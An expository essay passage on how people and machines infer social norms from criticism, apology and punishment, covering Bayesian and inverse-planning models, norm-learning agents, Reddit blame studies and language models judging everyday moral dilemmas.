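Many apologies are strategic, and others are little more than ritual. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) ran a laboratory game in which players could reduce one another's earnings. Offenders were especially likely to apologise when they feared punishment and when the victim couldn't easily tell what they had intended. Victims punished apologisers less than offenders who said nothing when intent was unclear, but more when the harm was clearly intentional. So victims didn't respond to the words automatically, and seem to have rejected apologies they could see were empty.

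Children may apply the ritual of apology more mechanically. Darby and Schlenker (1989), in *Children's reactions to transgressions*, told children about someone who damaged another child's property and later seemed either remorseful or happy about it. Apologising reduced the punishment children thought he deserved, even when he showed no remorse. Many had presumably learned that you are supposed to let it go once somebody says sorry.

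Szanton (2025) notes that people may also suspect adults who apologise in public of caring only about their reputation, and that high-status offenders seem less authentic than low-status offenders who did the same thing. One possible reason for this difference, based on the costly-apology model, is that a sum that would hurt most people matters little to a rich man, so paying it is weak evidence of how much he values the person he harmed.

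The lack of an apology is equally hard to interpret. In four studies, Guilfoyle (2022) found that people with more power were less willing to apologise and more inclined to make excuses or shift the blame. The critic's tone also matters. Hodgins and Liebeskind (2003), in *Apology versus defense*, found that men became more defensive when they imagined a harsher reproach, while women became less defensive. Chicago Booth's *What prevents us from saying sorry* describes a couple, Fran and Saul, who miss a flight because both made mistakes. Fran is willing to apologise, but she may say nothing because she isn't sure that Saul would apologise too. A listener might conclude that neither felt at fault, even though both did.

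Like a false excuse, an insincere apology can still show what the offender thinks the victim objects to. If Tom is only trying to placate Ruth, he still has to decide what to apologise for. "I'm sorry I read it out" fits a norm about private messages, while "I'm sorry I didn't ask you first" fits a norm about permission. If he chooses the wrong one, she may correct him, and her correction will be better evidence of her norm than his apology was. If he says "I'm sorry you were upset", he concedes only that she was upset, so he may be trying to sound apologetic without admitting that he broke a norm.

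The inference is weaker when the victim has a lot of power. A call-centre worker may apologise to a customer who is shouting about a correct charge for his own order. The apology shows that the worker expects the customer to want one, but not that anyone else thinks the worker or the company did anything wrong. Blum-Kulka and Olshtain allowed for such cases by requiring only one of the two people to see a breach.

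Rejected apologies can be more revealing than accepted ones. People who say "You're only sorry you got caught" accept that the offender regrets something, but they deny that he now sides with the rule he broke, as Goffman's apologiser is supposed to do. If the message was really about Priya, Ruth might answer Tom with "Don't apologise to me, apologise to Priya." She would be disputing who he had wronged, which his apology took for granted.

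## Mathematical models of learning norms from criticism

Suppose Lena, in her first week at the company, hears Ruth complain to Tom. Nobody has told Lena the office rules about messages. She can learn one from the complaint, but how much she should learn depends on why Ruth complained. Ruth may be defending a norm that everyone else takes for granted, or she may dislike Tom. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically, partly to explain how people solve it and partly to enable machines to solve it.

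### Punishment as a message

In the simplest theory, criticism works on Tom because it is unpleasant. People, like other animals, do less of whatever has brought them unpleasant results. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the importance of this principle in psychology to that of gravity in physics. Computer scientists call a program that learns this way a reinforcement learner. It adjusts its behavior to get as much reward and as little punishment as possible, regardless of why anyone gives them. If Tom learned only like this, he might stop reading out messages, or he might do it only when Ruth was away, since either would avoid her complaint.

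If Tom takes the complaint as a message, he will ask what Ruth wants him to know. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) looked for a task that would separate feedback as a message from feedback as an incentive. Their example is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and keep off the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was correct", he will soon reach the door. If he only wants biscuits, he should walk forward, go back, and walk forward again for as long as she keeps rewarding him. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. An owner who thought of biscuits as incentives would avoid creating one, for example by giving Fido a biscuit only when he reached the house.

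Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 steps, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would prefer to nothing. Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one cycle of steps that a dog would gain from repeating. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers expected of people using feedback to communicate. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, which neither theory had predicted.

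Ho and colleagues tested whether people would stop rewarding a dog once it began to exploit them. They had 180 people train virtual dogs controlled by learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted. Participants taught the second kind of dog the whole route. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path but generally did not learn to enter the house, because they got more reward by pacing up and down outside. Participants did not reduce these dogs' rewards. The task was possible, since simulated teachers that gave large rewards for reaching the house and punished mistakes taught every algorithm. People had the same trouble when the learners looked like children.

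This is good evidence that people don't plan their rewards and punishments as incentives, but weaker evidence that they mean to communicate, because a teacher who praised whatever pleased her, without thinking about the learner, would create cycles too. Teachers also became less generous as a dog improved. In one version, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, its total reward for walking round a six-step loop no longer differed reliably from zero, although participants still rewarded the correct steps in it.

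These experiments were about teachers. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, studied how people expect punishment to affect the person who receives it. Participants expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one. According to *Punishment*, a conference abstract that describes similar experiments, people sometimes even prefer punishments that take nothing from the offender, and they readily look for the message in a punishment. A simple reinforcement learner would ignore a punishment that takes nothing away. These results don't show that offenders get the message, but a critic who expects them to has a reason to choose her words carefully.

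People also punish when they can't send a message by doing so. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), participants paid to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved unfairly in a money game, even when that person would never find out about the punishment. They punished more often and more heavily when the person would find out. Ruth's complaint could likewise be partly a message and partly revenge, so Lena has to allow for both.

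### One complaint, two unknowns

Lena doesn't know whether it is wrong here to read out a private message, and she doesn't know whether Ruth is a fair critic or is hostile to Tom. Bayes' rule shows how she should revise both beliefs at once. Let *w* stand for whether the act is wrong, *h* for whether the critic is hostile, and *c* for the fact that she criticised. If *w* and *h* are independent beforehand, then

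P(*w*, *h* | *c*) = P(*c* | *w*, *h*) × P(*w*) × P(*h*) / P(*c*).

For each combination of *w* and *h*, Lena multiplies how likely it seemed beforehand by how likely such a critic would be to object in that case. She then divides by P(*c*), the overall chance of an objection, so that the results add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose Lena initially thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the act is wrong and a 0.3 chance that Ruth is hostile. A fair critic objects with probability 0.8 if the act is wrong and 0.05 if it isn't. A hostile critic objects with probability 0.9 if it is wrong and 0.6 if it isn't.

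| Is the act wrong? | Is Ruth hostile? | Chance beforehand | Chance that she objects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.2800 |
| No | No | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.1350 |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.0900 |

The products add up to 0.5225. The two rows in which Tom's act is wrong contribute 0.415, so after the complaint Lena should raise the chance that it is wrong to 0.415/0.5225, or about 0.79. The two rows in which Ruth is hostile contribute 0.225, so the chance that she is hostile rises slightly, to about 0.43.

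The criticism also makes Lena's beliefs about the office norm and about Ruth depend on each other. Before it, learning the norm would not have changed Lena's view of Ruth. Now, if a colleague convinces her that everybody reads out messages and nobody minds, she should raise the chance that Ruth is hostile from 0.43 to 0.84, because a fair critic would hardly ever have objected. If she learns instead that Ruth is fair, she should raise the chance that the act was wrong from 0.79 to 0.94.

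People who start with different beliefs about the act will also draw different conclusions about the critic, even if they start with the same opinion of her and hear the same words. Someone who was 90% sure that the act was wrong should end up thinking there is a 34% chance that Ruth is hostile, while someone who was 90% sure that it was fine should end up at 68%.

If Ruth says nothing, the chance that the act is wrong falls to about 0.18, since either kind of critic would probably have objected to a wrong act. But people often keep quiet for reasons such as fear. Suppose that Ruth voices only one in five of the objections she would otherwise make. Her silence then leaves the chance at about 0.47, hardly below where it started, so Lena should learn very little from silence in an office where people seldom speak up. She should still learn just as much from a complaint, because every number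 in the fourth column is divided by five and the factor cancels out.

The factor cancels only if critics hold back equally often in every row, which seems doubtful. Suppose a fair Ruth voices one objection in five because she worries about overblaming, while a hostile Ruth voices all of hers. A complaint would then raise the chance that the act is wrong to only 0.67, and the chance that Ruth is hostile to 0.79. The factor also fails to cancel if people take severe offences to a third party, as the diaries collected by Molho and colleagues suggest. A learner who knew only the average rate of silence would trust complaints too much in an office where people with a grudge make most of them.

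Tom's reply is evidence too. Suppose he would say "You're right, I'm sorry" with probability 0.6 if he had broken a norm and 0.1 if he hadn't, whether or not Ruth was hostile. After hearing this reply, Lena should believe the act was wrong with probability 0.96 and lower her estimate of the chance that Ruth is hostile from 0.43 to 0.35. If Ruth were his manager and he apologised to managers whatever he had done, the two probabilities of an apology would be nearly equal and Lena would learn almost nothing from his reply.

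### What observers infer about a punisher

People seem to draw conclusions about the act and the punisher together. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, gave 100 Americans five stories set in imaginary societies. In each, an authority caught someone doing something unfamiliar and could respond with no punishment, a mild one or a harsh one. Some stories described how much the authority cared about justice but not how harmful the act was, and others did the reverse. Participants rated both the act and the authority before they learned of the response, and again for each of the three possible responses.

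When the authority was supposed to be just, participants rated the act about 1.7 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. The difference was only about 0.8 points when the authority didn't care much about justice. The act also affected opinions of the authority. An authority who punished a very harmful act seemed 2.4 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing, but an authority who punished a harmless act seemed about 1.2 points less concerned.

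The researchers explain these results by "inverse planning". An observer imagines how someone with certain motives would choose between the possible responses, and then reasons backwards from the actual choice to the motives. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, a larger study with the same main title, give the fullest version. Leaving out some scaling constants, a punishment *p* is worth this much to the authority:

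*U*(*p*) = *a*ₜ × target(*p*) + *a*ⱼ × justice(*p*) + *a*ₛ × self(*p*).

Here target(*p*) is the harm to the person punished, counted as a negative number, and self(*p*) is what the authority gains or loses. The term justice(*p*) is highest when the punishment fits the wrong and falls if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. The three weights represent the authority's motives. An authority with a negative *a*ₜ wants to hurt the target, and one with a positive *a*ₜ wants to protect him. The authority tends to choose the response with the highest value but sometimes chooses another. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the three weights and the wrongness of the act.

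This model calculates the chance that a hostile critic would object from what the critic wants, whereas in Lena's example that chance was made up. The model also explains why punishment by an unjust authority teaches people so little. The wrongness of the act enters the formula only through justice(*p*), so if *a*ⱼ is zero, the authority would respond the same way however wrong the act was.

In the first of their four studies, with 358 participants, Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to five stories and used it to predict how average beliefs would change in a sixth. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.93 for wrongness, 0.96 for bias towards or against the target and 0.76 for concern with justice. The correlation for selfishness was only 0.32, but in these stories the authority had nothing to gain or lose by punishing, so there was little for the model to predict.

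They then used the same settings to predict the results of two new experiments, with 535 and 361 participants. One varied whether the authority was the target's ally or competitor, and the other varied whether the authority gained or lost by punishing the target. For comparison, they tried simpler models that predicted each belief on its own, using either the harm to the target alone or that harm plus the authority's gain or loss.

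| Change in belief about | Correlation for the full model | Highest for a simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern with justice | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.49 |

When participants were unsure about the act, they tended to learn more about it from unexpected responses, such as an authority punishing an ally or letting off a competitor. By the same logic, Lena should learn more about the norm if Ruth and Tom are close friends.

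Participants thought an authority who responded unjustly was more selfish, whatever the authority stood to gain, but the model didn't reproduce this. Participants may use "selfish" partly as a general word for a bad authority. The model's developers suggest linking selfishness and justice more directly in future versions.

A fourth study tested what happens when people who disagree see the same punishments. Everyone read that an authority had harshly punished four people, one a day, for an act called "daxing". One group of 57 had first learned that daxing was harmful. A second group of 52 knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority was just. After the four punishments, the first two groups differed by only 0.05 points in how wrong they thought daxing was. A third group of 56 had learned that daxing was harmless. Their ratings of how wrong daxing was ended up 2 points away from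 the first group's, and the two groups now also differed by about 1.7 points in how much they thought the authority cared about justice.

So an observer who decides that Ruth is vindictive may be reasoning just as well as one who decides that Tom was wrong, and more complaints may not lead them to agree. In this study, however, punishment never raised people's opinion of the act, and Radkani and colleagues say that the model would need further assumptions to predict that it could.

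Critics can also take their audience into account. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* presents an earlier model in which the punisher considers what observers will conclude about her values and chooses accordingly. Ruth might object partly because Lena, a new colleague, is watching. To interpret the complaint correctly, Lena would then have to allow for what Ruth expected her to think.

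All of these observers were judging punishments by an authority, but most criticism comes from equals or victims, and it consists of words. Radkani and colleagues leave reprimands for later work, and their model doesn't include a reply from the person punished. Confiscating someone's goods doesn't in itself tell him what he did wrong, whereas Ruth names the act and, with "You could have asked", tells Tom what he should have done instead. A model of criticism would have to use that information and account for whether she was telling the truth.

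### Machines that learn norms

A robot or program that joins an existing group is in Lena's position. In *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), the computer scientist Stephen Cranefield and colleagues observed that earlier programs learned norms either from people keeping them or from people breaking them. Their learner uses both to judge which norms are in force. Like any Bayesian learner, it can only choose among the possibilities its designers allow for. If the true rule is "ask before reading out a message" and the only candidates are "never read out messages" and "no rule", the learner will settle on one of these wrong rules.

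*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings* (Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that learns from sanctions. Each agent sees every sanction in the group, uses them to learn which behaviour is approved or disapproved, and has a built-in motive to punish in line with the rest of the group. The agents developed shared norms, which made the group better off under some conditions.

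This learner predicts what the group will punish without assessing whether a punisher is fair. Lena can discount a complaint if she suspects Ruth of a grudge, but this learner would treat a few hostile punishers as representative of the group. It would then punish the same behavior, and the other agents would treat its sanctions as further evidence of the rule. A rule that began as one agent's mistake could last this way even if nobody benefited from it.

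*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that can learn norms without criticism. The agents pick apples for reward in a simulated world. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, and cleaning it takes effort. The land is divided into territories, and the agents' appearances show their roles. A norm is either a prohibition, such as "don't take apples from someone else's territory", or an obligation, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% polluted, clean it within 20 steps".

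The learner watches what everyone does and assumes that they all follow the same norms while otherwise looking after themselves. If an agent keeps walking past apples that it could easily eat, a prohibition would explain why. For a set of norms *N*, the learner calculates

P(*N* | actions) ∝ P(actions | *N*) × P(*N*),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". To find P(actions | *N*), it works out how agents who were certain of *N* would behave. There are far too many possible sets of norms to check them all, so it approximates the answer. It then follows the norms that it finds probable enough, or tries out a sample of them for a while.

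Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that newcomers quickly learned the norms of experienced agents, and that the norms survived as new agents replaced those that died. The learners needed orders of magnitude less experience than reinforcement learners that pick up norms from sanctions. This makes sense because an agent that follows a rule continually gives evidence of it, whereas sanctions usually occur only after someone breaks a rule.

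The method is limited because this learner observes what people do but not what they demand of one another. It can therefore tell a norm from a habit only if it has an accurate estimate of their preferences. If it underestimated how much office workers like coffee, it might infer that they were obliged to drink it. A single complaint, or the lack of one when somebody ordered tea, would help correct the error.

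The learner also assumes that everybody else already knows the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan admit that this may be false, but it saves each agent from working out what all the others believe. It also lets agents who start with different beliefs converge on the same norms, because each treats the others' guesses as knowledge. This is useful when the group needs a rule and it hardly matters which one. But suppose a few agents happen to stay out of one corner of the orchard. A newcomer could infer that the corner is forbidden and avoid it, which would help convince the next newcomer. The apples there would go to waste, and no agent would have a reason to mention the problem.

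Unjust norms are no harder to learn than just ones. Since norms can depend on an agent's appearance, the learner could pick up a rule that agents who look a certain way must clean the river for nothing as easily as a rule that the others must pay them for the work. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a set of norms is guaranteed to be stable if the agents are sure enough of the norms and dislike breaking them enough. That condition doesn't depend on what the norms require. Ignoring what norms require is reasonable in a theory of how they persist, since unjust norms do persist among people, but it would be a bad way to decide which norms a machine ought to follow.

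A learner that could follow arguments might do somewhat better. If it asked why the corner of the orchard was forbidden and nobody could give a reason, it could lower its confidence in the rule. Asking wouldn't expose every unjust norm, because a community that makes one group do all the cleaning can usually give reasons for it.

### Whether people think like this

Ho and colleagues use equations to describe two kinds of learner, and their experiments test which kind people are good at teaching. They say explicitly that the equations are not models of their participants. Radkani and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their model describes computations in an observer's mind. The best evidence for this is that the model predicted the results of two new experiments without adjustment. Still, a model can give the same answers as people without reaching them by the same steps.

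One problem is that the correlations are between predictions and averages. If half the participants revised only their opinion of the act and the other half revised only their opinion of the authority, the averages could look like joint inference even though nobody had made one. Radkani and Saxe do have some evidence about individuals. Participants who had thought the authority more just beforehand had views of the act that changed more with the punishment. But this covers only one direction of the inference.

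The rival models were also rather weak, because none of the simpler models in the table includes the rule "if the punishment is harsher than the act deserved, think worse of the punisher". A person could follow that rule without any idea of probability, and it would produce much of the same pattern. Participants rated how harsh each punishment was, so researchers could test the rule on the existing data.

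Evidence also suggests that people stop reasoning this way when a problem gets harder. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018), participants inferred what an agent was trying to do. Inverse planning predicted their answers less well than a modified version that allowed for a bias about how predictable a plan is. As the task became more complex, ordinary inverse planning became less accurate, but the modified version did not. A row between six colleagues with a long history is more complex than a story with two characters and three possible punishments, so Lena may fall back on cruder rules there, such as siding with whoever has been kind to her.

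Inverse planning is also easy to extend. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), observers judged how much someone wanted a food from whether that person ate it and how much effort it took. These judgements also depended on how close the person was to someone else in the story, so the model included social considerations as well as wants and physical effort. The extension is sensible, since people do refuse food out of politeness even when they want it. But if researchers can add another motive whenever the model doesn't fit people's answers, a good fit is weaker evidence for the extended model until it has predicted something new.

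A better test would use the link between Lena's two beliefs. Suppose she hears Ruth's complaint on Monday and learns on Friday that nobody in the office minds having their messages read out. If she has kept track of how the two beliefs depend on each other, she should now think much worse of Ruth, although she has learned nothing new about Ruth's behaviour. If all she remembers from Monday is that reading out messages is bad and that Ruth can be a bit sharp, she will drop the rule and keep the same opinion of Ruth. In Radkani's experiments, participants learned about the act or the authority before they learned about the punishment, so they never had to reinterpret the punishment.

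## Recognising criticism in written language

In the mathematical models, a learner like Lena already knows that one person has punished another, and for what. A program reading an office chat has to infer this from messages that may not state it explicitly.

A simple sentiment program, which scores text by how positive or negative its words are, can misidentify criticism. Suppose Ruth finds her draft missing from a shared folder and writes to Tom, "Great, you deleted it again." Later she writes to a friend, "Horrible day. The storm wrecked the shed and I feel sick about it." The program would pick out the second message as the complaint, although Ruth blames nobody for the storm. It would miss her complaint to Tom because the only evaluative word in it is "great".

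Even a program that learned that "great" is often sarcastic before bad news could mistake thanks for criticism. If a junk file kept reappearing in the folder and Tom kept removing it, Ruth could send him the same message to thank him.

### What a program has to find

| Question | Answer for Ruth's message to Tom | What could mislead a program |
|---|---|---|
| Is she criticising anyone? | Yes | "Great" usually expresses approval. |
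| Whom? | Tom | In a group chat, "you" could be anyone. |
| For doing what? | Deleting her draft, and not for the first time | She calls the draft "it". |
| What norm does she imply? | Probably "don't delete other people's work" | She doesn't state one. |
| How strong is the criticism? | Moderate | She doesn't swear or raise her voice. |
| Does she mean it? | Yes | She doesn't mean "great". |

The norm is the hardest part to recover because the message fits more than one. Ruth may think that Tom should never delete her work, or only that he should ask first. "Again" adds a second charge, that he has done this before and should have learned. Tom could dispute that charge while admitting that he deleted the draft.

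Ruth uses none of the verbs on the verb map, so a program has to judge how strong her criticism is from her sarcasm, the word "again" and how she normally writes to Tom.

Sarcasm and joking also need different treatment. Ruth doesn't mean her praise, but she does mean her complaint. If she and Tom both knew that the draft was terrible, she might be joking and only pretending to complain. If she told a friend, "My boss just said 'Great, you deleted it again'", the criticism would be her boss's, and she might think it unfair.

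### A forum that hands out blame

Researchers who want many examples of blame often use "Am I the Asshole?", a forum on the discussion site Reddit. A poster describes a conflict and asks whether they were in the wrong. Readers can blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. They usually give reasons, and they vote for the comments they agree with.

In *The Blame Game*, Xi and Singh (2023) studied how the wording of a post relates to the verdict. They collected 32,696 posts from July 2020 to July 2021 and used language software to separate the poster from the other people in each story. Among other things, they measured how often the poster did something to somebody ("I told her") and how often somebody did something to the poster ("she told me").

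Posters who described themselves more as doing things tended to get more blame. The odds of blame nearly doubled with each one-unit rise in this measure (odds ratio 1.93). Posters who described themselves more as being on the receiving end tended to get less blame (0.53). A negative overall tone went with much more blame for the poster (3.18), so an angry account of a sister-in-law's behaviour may lead readers to blame the writer.

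The wording of a post may predict the verdict mainly because it reflects who did what. For example, a man has to write "I slapped him" if he slapped his brother, but not if his brother slapped him. These results therefore don't show that people can escape blame by rewording a post.

The predictions were also only modestly accurate. On F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, random guessing got 0.50, a model using Xi and Singh's measures got 0.65, and one using BERT, a language model of the time, got 0.72. These were relatively easy cases, because Xi and Singh kept only posts where the majority agreed with the top-voted comment, and dropped posts where the verdict blamed both parties or neither.

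The researchers also report that men were 53% more likely than women to receive blame, whether they had written the post or appeared in someone else's. The overall association was small, and men and women may post about different conflicts. When the researchers grouped posts by subject, gender was strongly associated with blame in only six of 47 groups. They call this part of their analysis more suggestive than conclusive.

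### What 369,161 posts add

In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied 369,161 posts and about 11 million comments from the same forum, dating from 2018 to 2021. They read several hundred posts and drew up a list of 29 types of dilemma, such as breaking a promise or giving away a secret. People then labelled 5,090 posts by type, and a program trained on those labels classified the rest. A post could belong to several types.

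For each post, the researchers calculated the percentage of verdicts that went against the poster, giving more weight to comments with more votes. The average was 31%. The table shows some of the types, using only posts in which the poster had done the thing being judged.

| What the poster may have done | Verdicts against the poster |
|---|---|
| Cheated in a trusting situation | 45.3% |
| Deliberately misled someone | 43.2% |
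| Passed judgement on someone | 42.7% |
| Harmed or offended someone on purpose | 39.2% |
| Overreacted to someone's behaviour or predicament | 38.0% |
| Harmed or offended someone by accident | 34.7% |
| Underreacted to someone's behaviour or predicament | 30.6% |
| Failed to do what a friend, partner or relative expected | 23.6% |

Two of these results support the experiments on how people judge critics, and suggest that people enforce norms about criticism on the forum too. Readers were harder on overreaction than on underreaction, much as participants in Kim and colleagues' study objected more to overblaming than to underblaming. Readers were also harder on people who passed judgement than on people who did deliberate harm, which Yudkin and colleagues had not expected.

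The gap between deliberate and accidental harm is only 4.5 points, although intention matters a great deal in experiments. This is probably because people choose what to post. Someone who hurt a friend out of spite knows he was wrong and has no reason to ask, so the deliberate harms on the forum are mostly ones the poster thinks he had a good reason for. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the worst harms are probably missing. A program that learned about blame only from this forum could give intention almost no weight.

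Most of the disputes are also about fairly ordinary matters. According to cmlab.dev's *aita overview*, which describes a study of more than 100,000 of the forum's dilemmas, they mostly concern what philosophers would call conventional norms, such as those about manners, family and communication. Posters evidently worry about being in the wrong over these too, which counts somewhat against drawing a sharp line between morality and convention.

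### One side of the story

Tom might ask the forum, "Am I the asshole for reading out a message I thought everyone had seen?" Ruth might ask, "Am I the asshole for being angry that a colleague read out my private message?" Readers could easily clear both. In a set of 10,826 posts from 2022 and 2023, the top-voted comment cleared the poster and faulted the other party 76.4% of the time. Posters may be in the right that often, since people with an obviously bad case have less reason to ask. But the other party never gets to reply, so the forum contains nothing like Tom's excuse or Ruth's "You could have asked."

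Reddit's users are also fairly young, with 44% aged 18 to 29. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked a representative sample of 510 Americans to describe a time when they had worried that they were in the wrong, and asked other people to rate the stories. The types of dilemma that were common on the forum tended to be common in the sample (r = 0.73), and those that drew more blame on the forum tended to be rated more wrong (r = 0.68). This supports the rough order of the 29 types, but it doesn't show that the forum's users and the public would judge the same story alike.

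Voting may also distort the verdicts, because the official verdict comes from the highest-scoring comment and readers can see earlier comments and scores before they vote. Yudkin and colleagues found that counting comments equally gave almost the same results as weighting them by votes (r = 0.96), so the votes add little distortion of their own. But an early comment could sway both later commenters and later voters, and this comparison wouldn't detect that.

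A single verdict also hides disagreement. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes Scruples, an earlier collection of 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements from the forum, in which readers were often divided. If 55% of readers blame Tom and a researcher records only the majority verdict, Tom looks as guilty as someone whom 95% blame.

### Norms from deleted comments

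Elsewhere on Reddit, people rarely ask for verdicts, but volunteer moderators remove comments they object to. A removal is a sanction, so it is evidence of a norm. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) used 2.8 million removed comments to work out the norms of 100 Reddit forums.

They saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which ones the moderators had removed. For each forum, they trained a program to distinguish its removed comments from an equal number that had stayed up. The average F1 score was 71.4%, well above chance but far from perfect. They then ran every removed comment through all 100 programs. This let them estimate, for example, whether the moderators of a science forum would have removed a comment posted on a gaming forum, which nobody can observe directly.

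Finally, the researchers sorted the comments into topics, and three researchers read examples from each topic and tried to name the norm. They found eight norms that held almost everywhere, including norms against personal attacks and racist slurs, based on comments that at least 96 of the 100 programs would have removed. Another 21 norms held in groups of forums and 15 in single forums. Moderators of some forums remove comments that only say thank you, presumably because hundreds of them would bury the discussion. Moderators of a forum for science questions remove theories that people half remember from high school.

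A removal doesn't come with a reason, and for 32 of the 100 topics, the three readers couldn't say what norm the comments had broken. They didn't have the surrounding conversations, and as outsiders they may not have known the forums well.

Written rules could fill some of the gaps. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, studied 100,000 Reddit forums and their rules. But according to Chandrasekharan and colleagues, about half of all forums have no written rules, and moderators enforce many unwritten norms.

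One of the eight widespread norms is not to abuse or criticise moderators. Moderators have an interest in removing such comments, whatever other members think of the comments. The programs can't take this interest into account, and neither could the simulated agents that learn from sanctions.

The programs also miss any norm that nobody has broken, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call a passive norm.

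Even a nearly universal norm may not apply in the forum where a comment was posted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) used the eight norms to estimate how common bad behaviour is on Reddit. It deliberately excluded breaches of local rules, and it notes that some forums choose to allow what the eight norms forbid, such as vulgar comments. A program that flagged vulgar comments in those forums would be applying norms that the forums don't hold.

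### Telling the machine the rule

A more direct way to teach a machine a norm is to state it. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that reads sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus." It records the behaviour, the place, whether the behaviour is obligatory, optional or forbidden there, and how often people do it. It records the last two separately because a forbidden behaviour can still be common. For example, people often cheat, but few of them think cheating is permissible.

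The system handles uncertainty with Dempster–Shafer theory, a relative of probability theory that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. When somebody states a norm, the system assigns 0.9 of its belief to what they said and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Each possible answer has a lower number, which is the belief that directly supports it, and an upper number, which adds all the uncommitted belief. Before the system receives any statements, these numbers are 0 and 1.

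In the researchers' example, a bus driver says "You may eat on the bus", so the interval for "eating is permitted" becomes 0.9 to 1. Then a friend says "You should not eat on the bus." To combine the two statements, the system multiplies the beliefs for each pair of answers, discards the pairs whose answers contradict each other and rescales the rest.

| Driver | Friend | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
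| Permitted (0.9) | Forbidden (0.9) | 0.81 | Thrown out |
| Permitted (0.9) | Open (0.1) | 0.09 | Permitted |
| Open (0.1) | Forbidden (0.9) | 0.09 | Forbidden |
| Open (0.1) | Open (0.1) | 0.01 | Open |

The last three rows add up to 0.19, so the lower number for "permitted" is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and the upper number is 0.10/0.19, or about 0.53. After the system adds input from a second friend, who is against eating, and from a stranger and a sign, which are in favour, its interval is less than 0.01 wide and lies just above 0.5. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish this state, in which the sources disagree, from the initial state, in which the system had no information.

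The example also shows a weakness in the system, which gives equal weight to the driver, the stranger and the sign, although on most buses the driver and the sign would settle the matter. It would also count two friends as separate evidence even if one was only repeating the other.

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 100 sentences that stated either a norm or how common something was, and 135 that did neither. It recognised all of the first group and wrongly found a norm in four of the second. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. But the researchers had chosen or written the sentences, and they tested the system on the same sentences it had learned from.

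One of the 135 sentences was "Karli yelled in the library." The system was supposed to find no norm in it, and the sentence doesn't state one. But if a librarian said it to Karli's mother, it would be a complaint, with the same form as Ruth's "You read my message out in the meeting." To recognise the complaint, the system would have to compare the reported act with a norm it already had. It had learned that you shouldn't yell in the library, so it was missing only the comparison.

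### Language models as judges

Large language models can interpret a complaint without hand-written rules. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models the 10,826 forum posts from 2022 and 2023 and asked each model to choose one of the forum's five verdicts and explain its choice in a paragraph.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The percentage of matching verdicts would be misleading, because a program that cleared every poster would match 76.4% of the forum's verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with the forum most, but its alpha was only 0.34. Claude Haiku cleared 86.9% of posters, while Llama 2 blamed 79.2% of them. GPT-4 mostly gave the same verdict when asked twice (0.85), so random variation doesn't explain its disagreement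 with the forum.

Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The study's finding about agreement may last longer. When more of the seven models gave the same verdict, a larger share of human commenters had given it too. Disagreement among models can therefore be a sign that a case is contested, even when no single model is a reliable judge.

Newer collections correct two faults in this kind of test. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and records how far commenters agreed about each one, from an even split to unanimity, so researchers can check whether a model's judgments are as divided or as certain as people's. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 to reduce the chance that they appeared in models' training data,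 because a model trained on a thread can repeat its verdict from memory.

### The right verdict for another reason

Sachdeva and van Nuenen print one post in full. The poster's 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, was too embarrassed to ask a shop assistant for an emergency contraceptive. The poster refused to buy it for her, so that she would learn to talk to people. The top-voted commenter blamed the poster, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also produced verdicts against the poster.

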